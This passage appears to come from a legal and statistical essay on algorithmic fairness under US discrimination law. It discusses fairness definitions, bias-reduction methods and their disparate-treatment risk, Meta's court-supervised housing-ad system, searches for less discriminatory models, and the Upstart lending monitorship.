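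Equal opportunity compares selection rates among capable applicants, as the earlier section on disparate impact did, where the ratio was 0.83. An employer could cite *Wards Cove* to support this comparison, but would lack outcomes for the people it rejected. As Raghavan and Kim point out, a developer has outcomes for everyone in the training data. For a hiring model, though, those people are usually past employees, who may differ from current applicants.

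Equalised odds also resembles the calculation in the previous section that separated the model's errors from differences in the applicants' ability. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's strict reading of causation, error rates could become much more important as evidence. No statute or leading case requires error rates to be equal.

None of the definitions accounts for the employer's justification or the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by calling their definitions "oblivious", meaning that the definitions depend only on people's groups, the decisions and the outcomes. They prove that situations with different causes can produce identical statistics. One employer might select 40% of one group and 20% of another using a careful test of the work, while a second might get the same rates using a needless requirement.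 Their fairness figures could match, but only the second employer would have trouble defending its practice.

The term "affirmative action" has different meanings in law and computer science. Xiang and Raji report that computer scientists have used "fair affirmative action" to mean achieving statistical parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible. Such a programme could amount to the racial balancing that courts have repeatedly struck down.

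### The dispute over error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination. They would usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. Even then, error rates will generally differ between groups, because they are averages that depend on how far people are from the threshold. A group with more people far above the threshold will have different error rates from a group with many people just above it, although both faced the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

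Their main example uses the Broward County data. Suppose a court detains anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. To equalise false-positive rates with the smallest loss of utility, it would have to detain white defendants at a 17% risk and Black defendants at 31%. It could also equalise the rates by making its predictions for Black defendants less accurate, but in their simulation the rates became equal only when those predictions were barely better than guessing. Equal false-positive rates are hard to defend as a goal if a model can get closer to them by discarding useful information.

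They also criticise calibration. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode repay loans equally often, a bank can produce calibrated scores from postcodes alone. It can then ignore applicants' income and credit history, and so reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

Corbett-Davies and Goel go too far in claiming that a single threshold on accurate risk estimates rules out unjustified disparate impact, because an employer can still be liable under Title VII for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. Their approach may also require using a protected attribute. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so an accurate score would have to take sex into account. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court rejected a defendant's due-process challenge to this in 2016,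 but an employer that scored applicants this way would conflict with *Manhart*.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends a version of the error-rate measure. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness concerns how to treat that person. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. In the hiring example, the employer rejects two capable people for every unsuitable one it selects in group A, and three for every one in group B. An employer that considers rejecting a capable person a serious mistake should want to know why it makes that mistake relatively more often in group B.

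Hellman accepts that unequal ratios do not by themselves make a model unfair, but she treats them as a reason to suspect that the data contain bias or that the model compounds an earlier injustice. Her position is therefore compatible with much of Corbett-Davies and Goel's statistical argument, since unequal ratios can be a useful warning even if they sometimes have an innocent explanation. Selection rates play a similar role in a disparate-impact case. Her argument gives much less support to forcing the ratios to be equal, which could hide bias in the data instead of correcting it.

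### Comparing individuals instead of groups

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares individuals rather than group statistics. It requires a model to give similar people similar chances. This resembles a disparate-treatment case in which a plaintiff points to a similar colleague who received better treatment. Hardt and colleagues note that it is difficult to find a suitable measure of similarity.

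Counterfactual fairness, developed by Matt Kusner and colleagues, requires that a person would have received the same decision if their race or sex had been different. *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024) describes disparate treatment similarly, as whether the decision would change if only the protected attribute changed. But the two tests can give different results. In the earlier model that penalised employment gaps, changing a woman's sex but not her gap would not affect her score. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever follows from her sex, so the model fails if she would probably have had no gap as a man.

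Anyone applying this definition has to decide which of a person's characteristics result from their race or sex, and which of those effects the employer may take into account. Lam argues that people's answers depend on whether they attribute group disparities to individuals' choices or to outside circumstances. An employer and a rejected applicant could therefore accept the same data and definition but disagree about whether the model is fair.

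## Which bias-reduction methods risk being disparate treatment

A developer who wants a model to satisfy a fairness definition can change the training data, the training procedure or the decisions based on the model's output. Almost every method requires knowing somebody's race or sex, even if only that of past employees. The legal risk depends on whose attribute the developer uses, at what stage, and whether particular people lose places because of it. Courts have said little about these methods so far, so the ranking below is an inference from cases on tests, promotions and admissions.

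| Method | What changes | When the developer uses the attribute | Risk of disparate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting more representative data | Whose records the model learns from | While gathering records | Low |
| Reweighting records | How much each record counts | Before training | Low if it corrects a proven error, otherwise moderate |
| Relabelling records | The outcomes in the records | Before training | Moderate |
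| Adversarial training | What information the model keeps | During training | Moderate |
| Fairness penalty or constraint | The formula the model learns | During training | Moderate to high |
| Group-specific thresholds | The cutoff each applicant faces | At every decision | High |

### Collecting, reweighting and relabelling data

If a firm trains a model on records of 4,500 men and 500 women, the model will mostly learn what predicts good work by men. The firm can look for more records of women, perhaps from other branches. It uses sex only to find out whose records it lacks, and the new model may be more accurate for everyone. New Haven's consultants did something similar when they oversampled minority firefighters. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court treated their careful design work as evidence that the exams were job related, which weakened the city's case for discarding the results.

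More data will not help if the same biased supervisors supply the extra ratings. It may also do little for a model that doesn't use applicants' group membership. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company whose hiring model counts elective computer science courses. Minority students have taken fewer of them, partly because they felt alienated in the curriculum, so the count predicts their job performance poorly. A model that gives the count the same weight for everyone will reject many strong minority candidates. The company could fix this by adding each applicant's group as an input, but that risks being disparate treatment.

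Reweighting makes some records count more than others. In the earlier example of biased supervisors, 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women received good ratings for equally good work. If the ratings had been unrelated to sex, each group would have received 500, so the developer chooses weights that restore that number:

women rated well and men rated badly: 500 / 400 = 1.25

women rated badly and men rated well: 500 / 600 ≈ 0.83

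The original model predicted a good rating for 42% of people with an employment gap and 52% of people without one. After reweighting, it predicts a good rating for 50% of each group, so a gap no longer counts against anyone.

An employer that can prove its performance ratings were biased has a good answer to a disparate-treatment claim, because it used the sex of past employees to correct an error and scores new applicants without knowing their sex. If the ratings were accurate, however, the same weights would hide a real difference in performance, and the employer's only reason for using them would be to change the selection rates. The method's legal risk therefore depends on the employer's evidence that the ratings were biased.

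Relabelling, also called massaging, changes the recorded outcomes. The developer trains an ordinary model, then marks the highest-scoring women with bad ratings as good and the lowest-scoring men with good ratings as bad, until the same share of women and men have good ratings. In this example, the developer changes 100 records in each group. A rejected man's lawyer could describe this as falsifying personnel records on the basis of sex.

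Other methods transform the features. Ho and Xiang mention rescaling test scores until the difference between men and women disappears. If the employer must also rescale each new applicant's score, it needs to know the applicant's sex, and the practice closely resembles race-norming.

### Training under a fairness penalty

Ordinary training reduces prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for a gap between groups, so that training reduces the sum of the two:

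total = prediction error + λ × (average score in group A − average score in group B)²

In the hiring example, calibrated scores would average 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B, so the penalty would be 0.04 × λ. If λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training. Raising λ narrows the gap but reduces accuracy. A constraint has a similar effect but limits the gap instead of penalizing it. With either method, the developer supplies each person's group during training, but the finished model does not take it as an input.

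Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use the term "disparate learning processes" for methods that use group membership in training but not in prediction. They recognise that these methods are legally attractive because they resemble the advance test design that *Ricci* permits and apply the same formula to every applicant. But they object that the formula may still sort people by group. If the other features reveal a person's sex exactly, a rule that doesn't take sex as an input can make the same decisions as any rule that does. Usually the features reveal sex only partly, and the model then favours people who resemble the group it is meant to help.

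Lipton and colleagues first demonstrated this on 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring in the simulation depended only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women, so employers had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring, though women had longer hair on average. A constrained model brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience, whom past employers would have hired, and selected some long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before. An employer could not defend hair length as a job-related criterion.

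They then used real applications from about 9,000 candidates for a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained models on half of the applications and tested them on the rest. The other features revealed little about gender. Given one man and one woman, a model could tell which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

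The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the most it could achieve. It also rejected 43 applicants who would otherwise have been admitted. Five of them were women whose records looked more typical of men, so a measure meant to help women hurt them, though the number is small and the bias was artificial. Separate thresholds for men and women raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with less than a 1% drop in accuracy.

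A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020), describes how the constrained admissions model narrowed the gap. It favoured applicants interested in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those interested in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This put women who wanted to study machine learning at a disadvantage, so the policy could deter the women who would make that field less male-dominated.

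Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets, on topics such as income and credit card default. Separate thresholds came closer to equal rates than the constrained model did on four of the data sets, at the same accuracy, and about as close on the fifth. The constrained model was further from equal rates than an ordinary model on two of the five.

### Looking inside a fairness-trained network

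The hair-length example left open whether large neural networks behave this way in practice. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". From nine of these labels, they formed 72 pairs, each with one label to predict and one to treat as the protected attribute. For each pair, they trained networks with twelve values of λ and checked how accurately a simple classifier could recover the protected attribute from each network's last internal layer.

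As λ rose, the attribute became easier to recover in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. It should have become harder to recover if the penalty had made the networks ignore it. In networks that predicted whether a person was "attractive", with gender as the protected attribute, the classifier's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that openly uses group membership. One part produces an ordinary score, f, and another guesses the person's gender, g, as a number close to 0 or 1. The final score is:

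F = f + a × g + b

The person receives a favourable decision if F is above zero. The term a × g is a bonus or a deduction for one gender, which has the same effect as giving that gender a different cutoff. By choosing suitable values for a and b, the researchers could imitate the fairness-trained network almost as closely as a second such network, trained from a different random starting point, did.

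They used the imitation to test what would happen if the network treated each person as the other gender. In the most strongly equalised models for predicting attractiveness, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when a model was retrained from a different starting point. Relabelling the data gave a similar result, with up to 35% of decisions changing. When the penalty had narrowed the gap only slightly, as in one test on smiling, few decisions changed and the researchers could not tell whether the network was treating people differently by gender.

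The experiment shows that fairness training can produce a hidden rule that treats groups differently. Hiring models may do this to a lesser degree, because a photograph usually reveals gender, while a résumé, like the admissions data, may reveal much less. The experiment also cannot identify a particular victim, because a decision that changed might have changed through retraining alone.

Lohaus and colleagues argue that these networks commit disparate treatment. Courts accept evidence that an employer systematically treated similarly situated people from another group better, and these networks can make different decisions about two people with the same f but different values of g. The argument is weakest where it assumes that two people with the same f are similarly situated. If supervisors underrated women, a woman and a man with the same predicted rating are not equally good workers.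 Lohaus and colleagues accept this as a defence, but only in narrow circumstances.

Adversarial training is meant to prevent a network from keeping information about the group. The developer trains one model to predict job performance and a second to predict the applicant's sex from the first model's internal layer. Training penalises the first model whenever the second predicts sex accurately, until the layer contains little that distinguishes women from men.

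Lohaus and colleagues did not test this method, but they do not expect their findings to apply to it, at least in the final layer. An employer could argue that the finished model is closer to being sex-blind than a model that merely omits sex as an input. The model is usually less accurate, however, because it also discards useful information that correlates with sex. That could weaken the employer's evidence that the model is job related. The developer also still used sex in training, and anyone who objects to the purpose will object to this method too.

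### Different thresholds for different groups

A developer can change the cutoffs without changing the model. Suppose the scores in the hiring example are calibrated and the employer originally selected everyone above 0.60. To equalise selection rates at 32% without adding places, the employer raises the threshold for group A and lowers it for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
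| Original threshold | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
| Selected | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Selected, would do it well | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| New threshold | 0.65 | 0.40 | |
| Selected | 192 | 128 | 320 |
| Selected, would do it well | 150 | 84 | 234 |

The 48 people in group A who lose their places have an average score of 0.625, so 30 of them would have done the job well. The 48 people in group B who replace them average 0.50, so 24 will, and the employer has six fewer good workers. The change also reverses the gap in equal opportunity. The employer used to select 60% of the capable people in group A and 50% in group B, and now selects 50% in group A and 70% in group B.

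An employer can change its selection rates by setting a separate cutoff for each group. It replaces the people in group A it was least sure about with the most promising people it had rejected in group B. Lipton and colleagues prove that no other method can reach the same selection rates more accurately. This method also keeps people ranked by how promising they are within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less promising woman because she has short hair.

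Using different cutoffs for different groups carries the most legal risk. An applicant from group A with a score of 0.62 can show that the employer rejected her because of her group and selected someone from group B with a score of 0.45. Section 703(l) forbids different cutoffs outright if the score counts as an employment test. Adding places for group B instead of taking them from group A would avoid displacing anyone already selected, but the cutoffs would still differ.

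The law therefore discourages the method that is easiest to understand and reduces accuracy the least. A fairness penalty may do much the same thing less precisely, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that it did.

### Whether race-aware model building is disparate treatment

Scholars disagree about whether that difference in form should matter. According to Lohaus and colleagues, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the safest course is to build nondiscrimination into the initial design rather than correct scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this depends on nobody knowing how the finished model reaches its decisions. Once an expert can show that the model behaves like a group-specific cutoff, the employer has less protection.

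Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) argues that using race to build or check a model need not be disparate treatment. Deborah Hellman accepts that changing a person's score because of race is disparate treatment. But she argues that, since liability depends on intent, a developer may sometimes let a model use race, for instance to decide which other facts are informative. The model that counts computer science courses is a good example for her view, because it would predict more accurately if it used the applicant's group. But the employer would then be applying different formulas to different races, and under *Manhart* accuracy is little defense for an employer that openly classifies people. The argument for using race is much stronger for an audit or a correction to the training data, because the employer then scores each applicant without using race.

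Jason Bent takes a stricter view of training. According to Lohaus and colleagues, he argues that combining racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race. He also suggests comparing the model's decisions with and without the constraint, and treating every decision that differs as evidence of disparate treatment.

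The comparison is unreliable for one person because retraining can change a decision by chance. Kim also questions whether there is a single "unfair" model to compare with. If several models are equally accurate, a rejected applicant cannot easily show that one of them was the right baseline. Bent's argument about intent is harder to answer, because a developer who adds a penalty for racial gaps has written the purpose into the code, whereas the employer in the *Feeney* line of cases merely foresees an effect.

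Bent would defend such methods as voluntary affirmative action, and Ho and Xiang would rely on the government-contracting cases. Ho and Xiang also point out a problem for public bodies that choose a blind method to look race-neutral. Strict scrutiny requires narrow tailoring, and a method is poorly tailored if it gives up more accuracy than necessary for the same gain in fairness. But the better-tailored method may have to classify people by race, which courts distrust most. Methods that use stand-ins for race, such as types of names, are less risky if the law is read formally, but Ho and Xiang warn that they invite gaming.

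In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel took the strictest position, that changing a system in order to alter its racial results is unlawful whatever the technique. This could make even reweighting a data set unlawful. The best counterargument is the passage on test design in *Ricci*. A developer who corrects ratings that undervalue women can give a reason that would hold whichever group gained, but there is usually no such reason for raising the fairness penalty λ until the selection rates match.

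Lohaus and colleagues think that fair machine learning needs new legislation. They argue that widening a process is more acceptable under US law than fixing its results, but learned models are so opaque that it is very hard to define fairness except by results. Their argument applies well to demographic parity, but less well to correcting a proven error in the data, because the developer can justify that correction without any target for the groups.

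### Meta's court-supervised system for housing ads

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made the best-known attempt to use such a method under a court order. The federal government sued it in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the suit challenged tools that let advertisers target people by protected attributes, a tool that found users resembling an existing audience, and the algorithm that decided which members of the target audience saw an ad. Meta settled at once, paying $115,054, giving up the look-alike tool for housing ads and promising a new delivery system. According to the agreement's text from the U.S. Department of Justice, Meta admitted nothing and there was no finding of liability, so the case is a weak precedent on whether the remedy was lawful.

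The remedy, called the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. Its measure of variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's showings. The eligible shares give more weight to people who see more ads. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 40% of showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is:

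½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.50 − 0.60|) = 0.10, or 10%

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta's engineers, describes how the system reduces that figure. The system estimates race from surnames and postcodes, counts ad showings in batches and adds random noise to protect privacy. When a housing ad competes for a place on someone's screen, a controller receives a numerical summary of that person's past activity and information on which groups the ad has underserved so far. It can then raise the ad's bid in the automatic auction for the space or, in a later version, lower it. The system combines the outputs of separate controllers for sex and race by vote, and breaks ties in favour of the more cautious option.

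The controller never receives the individual's race or sex. But training rewarded it for every extra showing to an underserved group and penalised it for every extra showing to an overserved group, so it could succeed only by learning which patterns of activity go with which group. Lipton and colleagues had criticised the same mechanism, using hair length as their example rather than online behaviour. In a two-week trial, the version that could also lower bids cut the number of ads above 10% variance by 76% for sex and 54% for race.

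The settlement required the system to keep variance to at most 10% for sex in 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 showings, and for estimated race in 81% of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* called the arrangement groundbreaking. Using totals that Meta supplied, an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, later verified that Meta had met its targets, including for May to August 2024.

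Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, for products and services such as golf and university courses, and switched the system on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as a housing ad. In all 18 pairs that measured race, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

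The adjustment brought an improvement, but the adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups compared saw the ad less. Imana and colleagues attribute this to Meta's design, because an alternative that splits an ad's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's measure, which counts showings instead of people. Under this measure, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. And because every ad above the minimum size counts equally, Meta could have met the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. Imana and colleagues found that the terms allowed this, but did not find that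 Meta did it.

Meta extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023 (*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, 2023), but the targets did not apply to those ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, about 43% of its showings went to Black users. The figure was 55–60% with an employment or credit label and 60–65% with no label, so the voluntary version had much less effect. The system also left out ads for education and health care, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*.

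The settlement expired on June 27, 2026, and no longer requires Meta to run the system. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced what would happen to the system after that date. The Justice Department's position had changed by then. Eighteen days before the settlement expired, the department's Office of Legal Counsel condemned neutral measures meant to alter racial balance, a description that nearly fits the system the department had required Meta to build.

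## Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity

A developer can also narrow a disparity by training many ordinary models and using the one with the smallest disparity, without penalising disparity during training or adjusting anyone's score. This is possible because many models with about equal accuracy treat individuals and groups differently, which is called model multiplicity. At the last step of a disparate-impact claim, a plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity. If several models predict equally well, it is hard for an employer to argue that it needed the one with the largest disparity.

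### Why equally accurate models differ

The model in the hiring example makes 260 mistakes about 1,000 applicants, because it selects 80 unsuitable people and rejects 180 capable ones. Another model could make the same number of mistakes about different people:

| | Original, group A | Original, group B | Alternative, group A | Alternative, group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected | 240 | 80 | 228 | 92 |
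| Selected, would do it well | 180 | 60 | 170 | 70 |
| Selected, would not do it well | 60 | 20 | 58 | 22 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% | 38% | 23% |

Both models are 74% accurate and give the employer 240 good workers, but the alternative raises the impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.61. Although 0.61 still falls short of the four-fifths rule, a plaintiff at this step only has to show a smaller disparity.

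*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. It does not claim that the improvement will be large. A model that makes few mistakes leaves few to redistribute, and developers cannot know in advance which changes will help. The paper is a short version of the same team's law review article *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*.

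Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate how good a model must be before a trade-off becomes unavoidable. They define a model's utility as its true-positive rate minus λ times its false-positive rate, where λ reflects how much the employer minds selecting unsuitable people. Some rule with equal selection rates will be at least as useful as the original model unless the original's utility exceeds this threshold:

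1 − min(n₁ / n₊, λ × n₂ / n₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of capable and unsuitable applicants. With λ set to 1, the hiring example gives:

threshold = 1 − min(600 / 420, 400 / 580) × 0.20 ≈ 0.86

original model = 240 / 420 − 80 / 580 ≈ 0.43

The original model is far below the threshold, so it is arithmetically possible for this employer to equalise selection rates without losing accuracy. But a rule could reach 0.86 only with perfect knowledge of how everyone would perform. The result therefore undermines the defence that a trade-off is inevitable, but it does not show that a usable alternative exists.

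### Running a search

A typical search has five steps:

1. The developer trains a baseline model, records its accuracy and selection rates, and decides how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap.
2. It trains alternatives by removing features, changing the settings or the type of model, drawing a different sample of records, or changing the random seed (the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training). It can also change the target. Black and colleagues cite models trained on US tax data, where the disparity fell when the models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud.
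3. It measures each model's accuracy and disparity on records that it did not use for training.
4. It discards any model that another candidate matches or beats on both measures. The remaining models form the frontier.
5. It chooses a model from the frontier, checks it on fresh records, and documents the choice and its reason for stopping.

Suppose the employer's search produces these invented results:

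| Model | Change | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | None | 74.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | New random seed | 74.0% | 0.52 |
| 2 | One feature removed | 74.0% | 0.61 |
| 3 | One feature removed, new settings | 73.5% | 0.72 |
| 4 | New settings | 73.2% | 0.66 |
| 5 | Five features removed | 71.0% | 0.85 |

Models 2, 3 and 5 form the frontier. An employer would choose model 2 if it accepted no loss of accuracy, model 3 if it accepted a loss of half a percentage point, and model 5 if it accepted a loss of three points. An employer that sets its tolerance only after seeing the table can justify whichever of these it prefers.

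Trial and error can miss less discriminatory models. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, use exact optimisation for simple linear models. Their program minimises a disparity, such as the largest gap between groups' false-negative rates, while keeping overall error rates within fixed limits. When they applied it to consumer finance data, they found that lenders' models could cause unnecessary disparities. Exact optimisation can also show that no better model of that type exists for a given data set, but it becomes much harder with complex models.

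### What retraining achieves and when to stop

Laufer and colleagues tested how much a developer could reduce disparity by retraining alone. They used two public data sets, one for predicting who earns more than $50,000 and one for predicting whether German borrowers are creditworthy. For each type of model and method of retraining, they trained 10,000 versions. They then repeatedly drew 100 of these, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and tested it on another.

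On the income data, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average version. The improvement was 1.7 points for logistic regression, the kind of formula shown in the first section, and 0.6 to 1.0 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests also gained a little utility, while logistic regression lost some. On the German data, which had fewer records and little initial disparity, none of the improvements was statistically significant.

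The version that looked best often did not have the smallest disparity on new records. Among random forests on the income data, it did only 30% to 37% of the time. A developer searching in good faith may therefore reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory, which is a good reason for courts not to treat every such rejection as evidence of wrongdoing.

Sceptics object that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule: the developer stops when the expected benefit of one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. In the simplest version, the expected reduction in the gap is at most:

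u × [1 − ((t − 1) / δ + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))]

Here u is the smallest gap so far, t is the number of models trained, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If the smallest gap is 15 percentage points and δ is 5%, the limit is about 1.1 points after 100 models and 0.15 points after 1,000. This limit is conservative because the formula allows for any better model having no gap at all. In experiments on public data, the actual gain fell to hundredths of a percent per extra model after about 60 models.

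An employer could show a court this calculation as evidence that further retraining was pointless. But the calculation covers only repeated runs of the same procedure, so a plaintiff could still argue that different features or a different target would have worked better.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The test starts from the hypothesis that no such model exists. Even if the data do not refute this hypothesis, an employer cannot claim to have proved it, because the data set may be too small to reveal an alternative.

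### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search concerns Upstart, a US lending platform whose model uses borrowers' education as well as their finances. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center had warned that using education data could disadvantage communities of color. In December 2020, the two groups and Upstart agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would act as an independent monitor.

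Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) found an impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for starting a search for alternative models. The monitor and its technical experts tried many combinations of the model's features and adjusted its settings. They ruled out alternatives that would create a serious new disparity for another group.

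To decide whether an alternative was good enough, they used Upstart's own measure of prediction error. Upstart calculates it by testing the model on several portions of its data and averaging the results. The monitor estimated that this average was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative whose error was at most 10 points higher should serve the business as well. Two alternatives received most of the attention:

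| Compared with Upstart's model | Milder alternative | Stronger alternative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor thought the milder alternative was probably viable, partly because it predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model did. However, Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended using the method on future versions instead.

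The monitor also tested a similar alternative on later loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. Small differences in testing may therefore disappear in use. This evidence is weakened because the monitor had used data that included the 2019 loans to decide which features to remove.

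Upstart rejected the 10-point allowance. It compares two models on the same portions of data and measures the difference between them. This is the better way to establish which is more accurate, because a portion full of unpredictable borrowers makes both models look worse, and measuring the difference removes much of that noise. An alternative model could be consistently less accurate and still fall within the monitor's range. The monitor's stronger argument is that even a real difference may be too small to matter. The estimated 3.6% loss of profit is not obviously trivial, but that estimate assumes Upstart's model was right about every borrower.

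Upstart adopted nearly all of Relman Colfax's other recommendations, but the two never agreed on this one. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax warned that companies requiring exactly equal performance would "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory model. Developers choose the baseline because it scores well on a particular measure, so alternatives often score slightly lower. This is consistent with the work of Black and colleagues, who count two models as equally accurate if their scores differ by no more than a small tolerance. The size of that tolerance largely determines whether an equally accurate alternative exists.

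### How much accuracy a company must give up

The law does not specify how much less effective an alternative model may be. According to Black and colleagues, some courts require it to be "equally effective", while agencies have sometimes accepted a comparable one. It is also unsettled how much extra cost a company must accept. Hays and colleagues note that HUD said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

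Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about what lenders do. Most who described a search said they removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. A few companies trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. At other companies, some modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in a performance score as meaningful. Business managers usually made the final decision.

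One interviewee asked why a lender that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would refuse to accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. This is also a good question for courts, because the loss a company tolerates in ordinary use is better evidence of its needs than a standard it adopts after being sued.

Lenders searched mainly because regulators inspected them, not because borrowers sued. A participant from one lender told Black, Bogen and colleagues that the company would not review its models without the legal risk. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit regulation, so lenders may now search less.

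### Is there a duty to search?

Black and colleagues argue that a company should have to search for alternatives before it uses a model with a disparate impact. In court, it would have to prove that it had searched reasonably as part of its business necessity defence. It would need procedures for obtaining or estimating demographic data, measuring disparities before and after deployment, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. It should spend more on this work when the disparity is larger.

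They find support in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, where a federal appeals court held soon after *Griggs* that a practice was not necessary if an acceptable alternative would serve the same purpose with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described proving an alternative as the plaintiff's task, but did not expressly reject the earlier approach. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), another appeals court also treated the lack of an alternative as part of what the employer must prove.

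This history gives courts some room to require a search, but the text of Title VII is a serious obstacle because Congress dealt with alternatives separately in 1991 and required the plaintiff to prove them. The practical case for a duty to search is stronger than the textual one. Developers already train and compare many models to improve accuracy, so measuring each model's disparity usually adds little work, while a rejected applicant would have to start from scratch.

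### Choosing a model because of its racial results

A company that compares models by their racial disparities uses race in some sense, but Black and colleagues argue that it does not classify any applicant by race or base any individual decision on race. They see the search as a neutral means of widening opportunity, unlike the admissions preferences that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023.

If the company searches before it assesses anyone, the process resembles the advance test design that *Ricci* permits. Multiplicity strengthens the comparison because, when a random seed decides which of two equally accurate models an employer gets, applicants who would have done better under the model that was not used have no claim that they earned its results.

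The same argument is weaker once the applicants are known. Nobody is entitled to win a lottery, but an employer that redrew the names until it liked the racial mix would be choosing winners because of race. An employer comes close to doing this if it tests models on current applicants and picks the one that produces the racial mix it prefers. Even a search on old records would not satisfy the Justice Department if the employer ran it to alter racial balance.

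Lenders have tried to reduce this risk by keeping race data away from the people who build models. Black, Bogen and colleagues report that some modellers could not see the results of the disparity tests, so they had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. One lender let modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, because it feared they could work out demographic information by trying enough versions. These precautions may help the lender deny that it classified anyone, but they make a good alternative harder to find.

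### What a plaintiff can propose

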